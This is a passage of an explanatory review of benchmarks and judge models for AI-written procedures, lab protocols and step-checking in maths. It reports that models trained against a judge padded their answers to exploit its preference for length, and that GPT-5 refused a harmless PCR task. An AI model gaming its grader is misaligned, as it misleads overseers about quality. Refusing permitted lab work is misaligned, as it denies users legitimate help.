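4. Make the goal more specific, tidy the steps and list the tools and materials.
5. Check the result and remove anything still invalid.

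This produced 351,162 procedures and cost $5,717. The test contains 500 from each topic, or 7,000 in all, and the rest are available for training.

Some of these choices make the test less useful for finding dangerous steps. Stage 3 removes commands typed into a terminal, so the test should contain almost no install scripts. In stage 4, GPT-4.1 had to keep only what contributes directly to the goal, choose one branch wherever the original had "if X, do Y", and rephrase or delete any step about what to avoid. A canning recipe could lose the instruction to use higher pressure at high altitudes, and a cleaning procedure could lose its warning not to mix bleach with acid. A judge that relied on the edited version would have no basis for penalizing a model that left out either one.

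### A pass or a fail

The model under test receives the goal, the list of materials and the required number of steps, and writes one short sentence per step. The judge then receives the goal, the reference procedure and the model's version. Its instructions describe the reference as "guaranteed to achieve the goal", but not as the only way to do so, and discourage using outside knowledge. The judge lists every critical failure it finds, with the step numbers involved. A procedure passes if the list is empty, and a model's score is the percentage of its procedures that pass.

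This rule avoids the problem with the Idaho audit, where a pest-control programme that put bait stations inside a food plant still scored 86%. *LabInstruct* (2026), which tests AI-generated videos of laboratory procedures, also tried a strict rule, under which a model loses all credit for completing a task if it misses one critical requirement. The models' ranking held under the different scoring rules. The choice of rule may therefore matter little when comparing models, though it matters a great deal to someone who has to follow one procedure.

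| Model | Procedures that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 30.2% |

These are all 2025 models, and newer ones would probably score higher. Longer procedures were harder for all seven. For GPT-5, each extra step multiplied the odds of passing by about 0.85, so five extra steps would lower a 68% chance of passing to 48%.

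The scores also depend heavily on the judge. After extra training, Qwen3-8B's answers passed 49% of the time with Chang and colleagues' own small judge, 41% with GPT-5 and 28% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Chang and colleagues compared models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four judges still ranked them in the same order, so no judge seemed to favour its own family. The judges in *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering solutions, also showed no favouritism, but each accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps, excluding those in one model's answers.

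Even a harmless refusal counts as a fail. One task was to copy a ring of DNA with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which heats and cools a sample in repeated cycles. GPT-5 declined to give instructions, so it failed.

The same task shows how inconsistent the judge can be about missing details. Neither Claude Opus 4.5's answer nor Gemini 2.5 Pro's gave any temperatures. Claude's answer called for "appropriate cycling conditions" and passed. Gemini's called for a program "optimized for whole plasmid amplification and nick repair" but failed because it did not give the temperatures, times and number of cycles.

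### How far people agree about a failure

A judge can only be as good as the standard for checking it, which here is human opinion. Chang and colleagues measured how far people agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Full agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested a minimum of 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

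| Question | Annotators | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Does the procedure contain a critical failure? | Early pilots | 0.273 |
| Does the procedure contain a critical failure? | Three selected annotators | 0.593 |
| Where is the first failure? | Three selected annotators | 0.307 |

In the pilots, many annotators either marked every difference from the reference as critical or overlooked indisputable failures because the text was coherent. They missed these failures even though they had a reference procedure to compare against, which someone cooking from a chatbot's recipe usually doesn't have.

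Chang and colleagues then added examples to the annotators' training, screened the annotators with a short test and chose the three who understood the task best. Alpha rose to 0.593, still below Krippendorff's minimum. By majority vote, about half of the 200 procedures contained a failure, so annotators guessing at that rate would disagree half the time. An alpha of 0.593 therefore means that two trained annotators disagreed on about one procedure in five, even though the team had left out procedures that required specialist knowledge.

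GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 83.0% of the procedures. How2Judge, a small open model that Chang and colleagues trained on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts, agreed with the human majority on 80.5%. Individual annotators agreed with one another 84.7% to 88.5% of the time on a similar measure, so both judges came fairly close to a single trained person.

The published percentages imply that the majority found a failure in 98 procedures and none in the other 102.

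| Judge | Faulty procedures passed | Sound procedures failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 of 98 | 18 of 102 |
| How2Judge | 20 of 98 | 19 of 102 |

If only one procedure in ten had a critical failure and How2Judge kept these error rates, about a third of its fail verdicts would be correct. A procedure that passed would have just under a 3% chance of a critical failure, down from 10%. How2Judge would then be useful as a first check on a craft project, but hardly enough for a medication schedule.

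Annotators agreed much less about where the first failure was, with an alpha of 0.307, possibly in part because a missing step has no obvious place. The judge reported the missing 30-day wait in the apartment sale as two separate failures. Always counting an omission against the step that comes too early would settle some of these cases.

Such a rule would not help when people see different faults. If one annotator fails a recipe for its temperature and another fails it for a vague instruction, they agree that it fails but not on why. The 0.593 may therefore overstate how much annotators agree about the errors themselves.

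Chang and colleagues score only whether a procedure fails, whereas the mathematics tests that inspired them look for the first wrong step. Scoring only failure is sensible for ranking models, but a cook also needs to know which step is wrong, and the step numbers the judge lists are less trustworthy than its verdict on the whole procedure.

Model judges also have trouble locating errors in other tasks. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether judges could find a planted step that did not follow from the rest of an argument. Judges that detected the problem often named a nearby step instead of the planted one. If a judge objects to step 7 of a recipe, steps 6 and 8 are worth checking too.

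### What a judge inherits from its reference

These agreement figures measure whether a judge reaches the same verdict as people who read the same reference. If the reference is wrong, the judge and the people can agree and both be wrong.

If the reference for the hamburgers gave 54 °C, the judge would have no reason to fail a recipe with the same temperature, and might fail one with 71 °C for contradicting the reference. If the reference gave no temperature, like most recipes in the cookbook audit, a recipe with 54 °C would not contradict it and could also pass. A strong model has probably learned the safe temperature for minced beef, but these instructions discourage it from using that information.

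Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether each of the 7,000 reference procedures would reasonably achieve its goal. It accepted 96.6% of them, all but about 240. This high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the references are sound, because GPT-4.1 had also extracted, filtered and rewritten the procedures and may well have accepted its own mistakes.

A reference can also produce false alarms. In one example from the judge's instructions, the reference recipe for red lentil dhal calls for soaking the lentils for eight hours. Another version calls for soaking them for 30 minutes and then simmering them until soft, which the instructions label a critical failure. But red lentils cook in about 20 minutes without soaking, so the short soak would not have spoiled the dish, although that version did break the goal in another way by not using an oven.

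Better evidence would probably help model judges. Ghafouri's judges, which looked for planted errors in the work of medical agents, wrongly flagged 39% of the correct records when they saw only the agent's commands and final answer. When they also saw the replies from the patient record system, that fell to 7%, and they became much better at telling faulty records from correct ones. For a recipe, the equivalent evidence would be a table of tested temperatures and times. Specialist training did not bring a similar improvement. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

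Chang and colleagues themselves warn that their score cannot replace expert review or actual execution where safety matters.

### Training a model against the judge

Chang and colleagues also used How2Judge to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each request and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned a reward for passing the judge, with smaller checks for a correctly numbered list and a length close to the reference's.

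| Model | Before | After | Gain | Gain according to GPT-5 | Gain according to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 43.5% | 13.2 points | 9.2 points | 9.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 48.6% | 10.1 points | 8.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.3% | 37.9% | 10.6 points | 11.1 points | 6.8 points |

GPT-5 and Gemini also found large gains, so the improvement wasn't limited to How2Judge's scores. But How2Judge was trained on GPT-5's verdicts, so Gemini's lower figures are the more independent check. All three judges used the same references, so the results can't show whether the models became less likely to repeat mistakes in those references.

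When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on science procedures, its score on food procedures rose by 7.5 points, nearly as much as the 8.1 points it gained from training only on food procedures. A model is unlikely to learn the safe temperature for a hamburger from science procedures, so most of the gain probably came from general habits, such as including every necessary step and giving specific instructions. These habits are useful, but they can also make a wrong temperature look more convincing.

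Late in Olmo 3 7B's training, Chang and colleagues repeated the same web pages up to ten times. The model became far better at predicting the pages' text, but its score on procedures from those pages rose by at most 3.3 points.

Length mattered more. Without the reward for staying close to the reference's length, Qwen3-4B's answers grew to 1.34 times that length and its score reached 54.4%. Qwen3-8B's answers grew to 1.53 times the reference length and scored 67.0%, almost the same as GPT-5, a far more capable model. Chang and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the models had learned to exploit the judge's tendency to score longer text higher. In earlier experiments, they had found that rewording a procedure to make it longer could raise its score, even when they tried not to add information.

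Some of the extra length may have been useful, since a longer answer may include a cooking time that a short one omits. Human readers could have separated useful detail from padding, but Chang and colleagues did not report any human grading of these answers. Even with length control, a version 10 percentage points longer relative to the reference had about 15% higher odds of passing for most of the models tested.

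### Writing a valid plan and finding a wrong step

A model that can write a good procedure should, in principle, be able to find a bad step in one. In *STEPBENCH*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities on the same 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of how-to articles. They used GPT-4.1 to select suitable procedures, remove unnecessary steps and correct the order. Four of their tasks have a known answer. They scored the rest with a small judge model, which they trained on GPT-5's verdicts using Chang and colleagues' definition of critical failure.

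| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the missing last step from four options | 75.7% | 78.8% |
| Choose a missing step anywhere in the procedure from four options | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| Find a step that comes from another procedure | 66.5% | 71.1% |
| Put shuffled steps in the right order | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| Write the next step (judged) | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| Write the whole plan (judged) | 92.1% | 92.1% |

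GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, wrote plans that the judge considered valid 92.1% of the time, but it found the replaced step only 66.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash found it most often, 71.1% of the time. Half the procedures have four steps or fewer, so guessing would find the replaced step roughly a quarter of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for writing and checking are hard to compare, so the gap between them may be less alarming than it looks.

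GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 92.1% depends on the judge. On 200 plans that people had labelled, Rahmani and colleagues' judge matched the majority label 82.5% of the time and rejected about 15% of the acceptable plans. At that rate, a model that wrote only acceptable plans would score 85%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, so the judge must have been more lenient with its plans than with those in the sample. Its good plans may have been easier to recognise. Length may also have helped, because Rahmani and colleagues set no length limit for whole plans, and their judge's instructions are nearly the same as those of How2Judge, which rewarded length.

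GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of valid plans was also 15.7 points lower on 214 procedures from articles published in 2026 than on older material, after adjustment for topic and length, while its score for finding the replaced step hardly changed. That drop would close more than half of the gap. The models may have remembered some of the older articles, but Rahmani and colleagues caution that the newer set also differs in other ways, including shorter descriptions of the goal.

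The 66.5% score, however, may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. When annotators compared a sample of the tidied procedures with the originals, they accepted only 81.5%. The rest may be missing a necessary step or have steps in the wrong order, so a model could find a genuine fault and still be marked wrong. But these flawed procedures can't explain all the misses. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every one of them, it would have found the replaced step in only 82% of the sound procedures.

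GPT-5.6 Sol also answered without reasoning at length first. Such reasoning might have helped, though it made little difference to Qwen3-32B, which scored 57.3% without it and 58.4% with it at finding the replaced step.

In another respect the task was easier than real checking, where a cook, for example, doesn't know in advance whether a recipe contains an error. Each model was told in the prompt that one step was wrong and had only to identify it, so it could not raise a false alarm on a correct procedure.

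A model's skill at writing procedures is not good evidence that it can check them. Between Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-32B, the rate of valid plans rose from 11.2% to 73.8%, but the rate of finding the replaced step rose only from 49.7% to 57.3%. Across all the models, though, those that wrote better plans tended to find more wrong steps.

None of this shows how often a model would notice 54 °C in a hamburger recipe. The replacement step was a whole action from another procedure on a related subject, so a reader could sometimes spot it without knowing any exact values. It could also be harmless in its new place, leaving the missing original step as the only real fault. StepBench comes closest to testing for a wrong number in its multiple-choice tasks, where one wrong option can be the right action with different quantities. But in those tasks the model can compare the two options side by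 side.

Model judges seem to be better at noticing actions that make no sense than errors of substance. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tested judges on plans for household tasks, and they caught a plan that switched a microwave off before switching it on. But one judge deleted a correct step from a plan to set a table because it mistook the second plate for a repeat of the first. In *EngTrace*, four judges flagged at most about a third of the planted conceptual errors. A wrong cooking temperature is more like those errors than the microwave mistake, because the step containing it still makes sense.

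## Planted and natural errors in laboratory protocols

StepBench's replacement steps came from other procedures, so some looked out of place. Researchers who test models on laboratory protocols usually plant less obvious errors. They change one thing in a protocol that experts accept, then ask a model to find or fix the error.

Agarose gel electrophoresis is a routine technique that sorts pieces of DNA by size, using an electric current to pull them through a gel.

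1. Dissolve 1 g of agarose in 100 ml of buffer, a weak salt solution, by heating.
2. Pour the liquid into a tray with a comb that forms eight wells, and let it set for 30 minutes.
3. Remove the comb and cover the gel with the same buffer.
4. Mix each of the eight DNA samples with loading dye, which makes them dense enough to sink.
5. Pipette one sample into each well.
6. Run the gel at 100 V for 45 minutes.

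| Planted error | Altered version | Clues to the right version |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced value | Step 6 gives 5 V, so the DNA barely moves | Other gel protocols |
| Deleted step | Step 4 is missing, so the samples float out of the wells | Step 5 needs samples that sink |
| Inconsistency | Step 4 has twelve samples | Step 2 gives eight wells |
| Vague instruction | Step 6 gives "a suitable voltage" | None in the text, and several voltages would work |

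A good test also includes changes that don't matter. For example, halving both amounts in step 1 gives a thinner gel of the same concentration, and a checker that flags this change is only detecting unusual text.

### Finding the fatal change

BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) tests whether a model can identify the mistake in a laboratory protocol that would make the experiment fail, and ignore harmless changes. The model answers in its own words, and another model grades the answer. The protocols cover 11 techniques, including DNA sequencing and the polymerase chain reaction. Graduate students scored 38%, and OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 36%.

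Recent scores are scarce. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open models, from 12.5% for Qwen3-Coder to 25.0% for gpt-oss-120b. LLM Stats lists 37% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, about the same as the graduate students. All these models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about today's leading models. The scores also don't distinguish failures where the model chose a harmless change from those where it found nothing.

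*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger set of tests built from nearly 27,000 protocols. To create errors for the error-recognition test, a language model altered a reagent, a value or an operation, and biologists reviewed every item in the final test. The model under test is given one step and a short description of its context, and judges whether the step is valid. The published rates imply that about half the steps were wrong, so we can calculate how often models raised false alarms.

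| Model | Accuracy | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 56% | 16% | 4% |
| o3-mini | 62% | 30% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 51% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 66% | 40% |

Accuracy alone doesn't show how o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 differ. On a 20-step protocol with one wrong step, o3-mini would raise about one false alarm but miss the error 70% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 would miss the error a third of the time but raise nearly eight false alarms. Neither would help a biologist much in deciding whether to start the experiment.

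A model can also flag a wrong step for the wrong reason. When Liu and colleagues had the models reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 84% of the wrong steps, but its score for giving the true reason was only 45%, and GPT-4-turbo's was 15%. A biologist who follows a mistaken explanation may change the temperature and leave the wrong reagent in place.

With access to the protocol collection, a system based on existing models did much better, flagging 84% of the wrong steps with an accuracy of 82%. But the test items came from the same collection, so the system may sometimes have found the original protocol or a very similar one. On 108 questions from another benchmark, the collection raised accuracy by only about four points.

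The models also had to put shuffled steps back in order. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reproduced the exact order 52% of the time. Its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.81, so about 90% of step pairs were in the right order. Requiring the exact order is strict, because some steps can safely be swapped, but a single pair in the wrong order can ruin an experiment. For example, the gel's samples can go into the wells only after the comb comes out.

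### Explaining a failed experiment

Someone troubleshooting an experiment has a failed result to work from, a clue that someone checking a protocol lacks. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench gives the model this clue. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols that they had used and that were not available online, then wrote three questions for each. Each question introduces a realistic error, such as a poor technique for breaking up a sample, and describes the failed result. The model has to identify and correct the error.

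Twelve other scientists with PhDs also took the test. Only about one in five of them scored above 36.4%, the group's 80th percentile. In August 2025, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that every model tested scored below that, with OpenAI's o3 the closest.

Newer models score well above it. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly less than for the older GPT-5.5. In September, OpenAI reported 48.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The difference between Sol and Astra is less than one question out of 156.

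OpenAI uses the test to judge whether a model needs safeguards against biological misuse, so it also reports a score that counts refusals as successes, which is 63.5% for Astra. The gap between the two scores implies that Astra refused about 15% of the questions and answered about 57% of the rest correctly.

OpenAI is considering retiring the test. It thinks the test may be nearly saturated, meaning that better models would no longer score much higher, even though the best models fail half the questions. This may be because a failed experiment often has several plausible causes, and the answer key accepts only the one the question's author had in mind. If so, a score of 48% understates how useful the answers are.

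Another comparison shows that models recognise a correction much more easily than they produce one. ProtocolQA is a set of 108 multiple-choice questions about published protocols with glaring errors. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol got 83% of them right. When OpenAI rewrote the questions so that the model had to supply the correction itself, as a biologist with a faulty protocol would, the same model scored 43.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as successes, still below the experts' 80th percentile of 54%. The two versions are also graded differently, but the listed options probably account for most of the gap between 83% and 43.5%.

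### Repairing the protocol

Li and colleagues tested repair directly because LabCompiler has to correct a protocol before translating it. They generated about 4,000 candidate protocols, each with one of the four kinds of error in the gel example, and kept 600 of each kind after automated checks. They used 500 of each kind for the test and the other 100 for practice. Five biologists with doctorates reviewed a fifth of the test protocols.

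The model had to name the kind of error and rewrite the protocol. A full repair earned 2 points, a partly correct repair earned 1, and a repair that failed or introduced a serious new error earned 0. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the repairs, and the researchers converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100. Biologists also scored 30% of the answers, and their average scores across the tasks they audited were within two points of the AI judges'. This agreement is enough for comparing models, though individual grades may still differ.

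In each cell, the first number is the percentage of errors named correctly and the second is the repair score.

| Planted error | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | LabCompiler, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced value or reagent | 79 / 61 | 73 / 53 | 86 / 64 |
| Inconsistent steps | 54 / 56 | 48 / 55 | 67 / 72 |
| Deleted step | 78 / 39 | 80 / 39 | 94 / 44 |
| Vague instruction | 47 / 25 | 48 / 27 | 64 / 35 |

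The repair score counts a partial repair as half a full one, so it isn't the percentage of protocols repaired. Claude Opus 5 scored 39 for deleted steps, which it could have reached by fully restoring 39% of them and failing on the rest, or by partly restoring 78%. Either way, at least 61% of the protocols with a deleted step still had something wrong with them afterwards.

Identifying an error as a deleted step takes much less information than restoring the step. A model can identify the deletion if it detects that samples are going into the wells without anything to weigh them down. To restore the step, it must also identify the missing material as loading dye and determine how much to add and when. A random guess among the four kinds of error would be right about a quarter of the time, but there are countless ways to write the missing step incorrectly.

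Inconsistencies are an exception, since Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol were slightly better at repairing them than at naming them. For example, a model might call twelve samples in an eight-well gel a wrong value, which is the wrong label under the researchers' scheme, and still make the protocol work by changing twelve to eight.

The repair scores seem to depend mainly on how much of the correct answer remains in the protocol. When the error is an inconsistency between steps, the correct value is usually still in one of them, and six of the seven models tested without special software repaired this kind of error best. When a value has been replaced, the correct one is gone, but a model may know it from similar protocols. This gives better models an advantage, and scores ranged from 29 for MiniMax-M3 to 61 for Claude Opus 5. Scores for deleted steps ranged only from 26 to 39. A deletion can remove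 several details, and the later steps may show only that something is missing.

Repeated checking also helps more with some kinds of error than others. LabCompiler can review its own repair and try again up to 12 times. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the repair score by 10.4 points for inconsistencies and 9.1 for replaced values, but by only 3.3 for vague instructions and 1.7 for deleted steps. Rechecking can reveal that two steps disagree, but it can't recover a volume that is missing from the protocol.

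The low scores for vague instructions are partly due to the grading. One altered protocol says to add "an appropriate amount of buffer" where the original specified 500 µl of a particular salt solution. If the protocol gives no basis for choosing a volume, the safest response is to ask, and LabCompiler is designed to leave such questions to a person. But an unresolved defect scores 0, so a model that guesses 500 µl could score higher than one that asks. Grading a medication schedule this way would reward guessing when the model should ask.

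Every protocol in the test contained an error, so the scores don't measure how often a model would make unnecessary changes to a sound protocol. A laboratory that put all its protocols through such a system would need to know that rate, because an unnecessary change can introduce an error.

### Errors that students made

Li and colleagues also collected 259 protocols with natural errors from teams in iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. Experts found the error in each protocol and wrote a correction. The table compares three versions of the same underlying model. It again lists the percentage of errors each version named, followed by its repair score.

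| System | Planted errors | Students' errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 51 / 36 | 44 / 40 |
| The same model in LabCompiler | 67 / 47 | 54 / 46 |
| The same, after practice on planted errors | 78 / 54 | 77 / 56 |

LabCompiler practised on the 400 protocols with planted errors that had been set aside for this purpose. It tried to repair them, compared its attempts with the originals and saved general lessons in a text memory. This practice also helped it name natural errors. The lessons raised the share of students' errors it named by 22 percentage points, compared with 11 points for new planted errors, although none of the students' protocols contributed to the memory.

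The similarity may partly reflect how the experts chose the protocols. They kept only those with one clear main error that fitted one of the four kinds and had a defensible correction. This would have excluded a protocol with three minor faults, or one that experts could not agree how to fix. The selection made the scoring reliable, but it also made the students' errors more like planted ones.

### Changes that working scientists made

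Scientists also change protocols on purpose, and a sensible change to one step can make a later step wrong. For example, a biologist who doubles the agarose to separate smaller pieces of DNA will usually have to run the gel longer. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such consequences. The researchers, who work at Benchling, compared published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted in the company's software, which many laboratories use to record experiments.

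The differences produced 149 tasks from 96 protocols. Each task has a question a scientist might ask and a list of points a good answer should cover, weighted by importance. At least two PhD scientists reviewed each task. According to *K-Bench* (2026), the mix of tasks comes from laboratory practice rather than the researchers' imagination. In a quarter of the tasks, the model has to audit a plan for missing, misplaced or unsupported steps, which is close to checking a procedure.

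Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit on average, GPT-5.6 Sol 47.1%, and the other seven models between 34.1% and 45.7%. All nine models could search the web. Claude would have scored 75.3% if only its best answer out of ten had counted for each task, but a scientist who could always identify that answer might not need much help from a model.

The scores depend somewhat on the judge. GPT-5.6 Terra graded all the answers. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, it raised its own score by 10.6 points and the other models' scores by 2.5 to 7.3. It may have favoured its own answers, although the stronger models generally gained more than the weaker ones. Claude ranked first with either judge.

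Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes typical failures as answers that seem sensible on paper but overlook how experiments behave. Models accepted a measurement without considering calibration, or treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't. A planted error rarely tests for these failures, because someone has to write it into the text, and they come from something the text never mentions.

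Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks and did not have people attempt them, so the 59.2% figure does not measure everyday reliability or how Claude compares with a biologist.

### A model's own mistakes

None of these tests uses errors that a model made while writing a protocol. There does not seem to be a published study in which biologists marked every wrong step in a large set of protocols written by current models. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who had ten models write protocols and compared the results with the original protocols.

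Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result, with close matches for only 43% of the original steps. Of the steps each model wrote, between 20% and 32% matched a step in the original. If the unmatched original steps were all necessary, omissions would be by far the most common error, which would match what Wu and colleagues found for severe errors in medical advice.

The figure probably overstates how many steps were omitted. A program counted two steps as a match if their similarity in meaning was above a fixed threshold, so a model that combined three short steps into one could appear to have left some out. Some of the original steps may also have been optional. The program would probably also miss many wrong numbers, as a word-overlap score would.

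Still, average scores depend on the mix of errors. Li and colleagues' test has equal numbers of all four kinds, and Claude Opus 5 names 65% of them on average and scores 45 for repairing them. If 60% of a model's own errors were missing steps, 20% were vague instructions and the other two kinds made up 10% each, the same results for each kind would mean that Claude named 70% of the errors but its repair score fell to 40. The error recognition test in *BioProBench* has no missing steps, so its results may not apply to the most common fault.

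Planted and natural errors may also differ in the text around them. Researchers plant an error in a detailed protocol that people wrote and often used, so the correct steps help reveal the wrong one. A protocol written by a model may have several errors, and if it is vague throughout, a wrong value has fewer details to contradict. This difference could also affect checkers that learn from planted errors, such as Shao and colleagues' BioPRM.

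A direct test would be fairly simple, though expensive. One model would write several hundred protocols for ordinary techniques, and biologists would mark the errors without knowing what any checker had flagged. Researchers would then correct copies of the protocols, plant errors of the same kinds in the same proportions, and compare a checker's recall on the two sets. Repeating the comparison with a checker from another developer would show how much of any gap came from mistakes that the writer and the checker share.

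## Models trained to check each step

Researchers can prompt a general model to judge a protocol, or they can train a model only to score steps. Such a step checker, called a process reward model, estimates the probability that each step is correct. The idea comes from mathematics, where a solution is also an ordered list of steps and the final answer is easy to check.

### Right answers from wrong steps

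*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a model on school maths problems. Outcome supervision uses only the final answer. Process supervision also uses the steps, in this case by training the model to imitate human-written solutions. The two methods produced similar shares of wrong answers, 23.5% for outcome supervision and 22.3% for process supervision. But among solutions with a right answer, 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% from the process-trained model. One solution, for example, stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still got the right number of face masks. The raters often disagreed, so the size of the gap in wrong steps is uncertain.

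Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome supervision suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process supervision suits the rest. For example, guests' enjoyment of their hamburgers is an incomplete measure, because they may still fall ill two days later.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) paid people to label steps directly. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and a checker trained on the PRM800K labels picked the solution it scored highest for each problem. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time, clearly better than those of a checker trained only on final answers. The checker trained on step labels also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of checker learned from the same solutions.

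The step checker also did better on exams in related subjects. On 60 questions from an American school chemistry exam, the answers it picked were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the outcome checker. These questions have definite answers, like maths problems. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether such training would help a model find errors in medicine, law or biology.

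### Labelling steps without people

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) produced them automatically in *Math-Shepherd*. They cut a solution off after a given step and had a model finish it eight times. The step's soft label is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. Its hard label, which they used for training, is "good" if at least one attempt reaches it. If three of the eight attempts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is "good".

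The label therefore measures whether a model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step can count as good because the model later corrects it. If the model fails to finish a hard problem from a correct step, that step counts as bad. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared labels of this kind with a model judge's on 860,000 samples. The two methods agreed on the error's location in only about 40% of them. A checker trained on that 40% clearly outperformed one trained on all the automatic labels.

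Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, avoid the problem by using puzzles whose rules a program knows completely, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels. The program can work out exactly what any move does, and grades it on a five-point scale:

- 0 if the move is impossible because something it needs is not in place
- 0.25 if it is possible but makes the goal unreachable
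- 0.5 if the best plan from there has to go back to an earlier position
- 0.75 if it is valid but not part of a best plan
- 1 if it is part of a best plan

This method produced about a million labelled steps from nearly 15,000 puzzles. Adding them to the usual maths data improved checkers on both mathematical and other reasoning. The lowest grade closely matches a missing step in a recipe, such as heating the pan before frying patties. But the labels are exact only because somebody wrote down all the rules, which for hamburgers would have to include cooking the patties to 71 °C.

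### Tests that exposed weak checkers

Early studies judged a checker by how well it picked solutions, which doesn't show whether it can find an error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested error-finding directly. The researchers collected 3,400 solutions written by twelve models, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each or confirmed that there was none. The experts had reference solutions but still disagreed so often that the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions.

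A checker has to name the same step as the experts. Its F1 on this test combines its accuracy on faulty solutions with its accuracy on sound ones, so a checker that never flags anything scores zero. (The F1 scores for biology protocols below combine recall and precision, as before.)

| Checker | School problems | Hardest olympiad problems | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, trained on automatic labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
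| Zheng and colleagues' checker, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini, prompted, reasons before answering | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The checker trained on human labels did much better than the one trained on automatic labels, but two general models with no special training beat both. On the hardest problems, 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% on school problems. Automatic labels based on reaching the right answer will miss many of those errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that step annotations remain particularly important for this test.

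For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert several kinds of errors into correct solutions, giving 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps. People scored 83.8 out of 100 and the best model scored 68.8. Trained checkers did badly when a solution lacked a condition it needed, averaging 54.4 compared with 81.6 for people. They averaged 95.3 at accepting different correct solutions to the same problem, but those solutions contain no errors, so a checker that rarely flags a step will score well. One small model scored 100 on these solutions and 45.6 on those with missing conditions.

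Part of the weakness comes from judging a step before seeing what follows it. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that also reads the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. Adding the later steps reduced how often it put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7% of cases. Without them, it often objected to odd-looking detours that later steps justified. The larger version averages 75.8 on ProcessBench, the best of the trained checkers compared in the paper but well below the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024. Although trained only on maths, it also located 54.0% of the first errors in the work of AI agents, compared with 45.0% for the best system based on GPT-4.1.

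Many checkers still do poorly on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used proofs that leading models wrote for recent, difficult questions, and people spent over 500 hours labelling the steps. A leading trained checker scored 37.3 on finding the first error in these proofs, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. General models also have trouble locating and explaining errors. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an acceptable explanation and location of the error.

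### Why a procedure is not a proof

A maths checker can usually judge a step from the problem, the earlier steps and the rules of algebra, but a procedure relies on facts about meat, enzymes or drugs that may not appear in the text.

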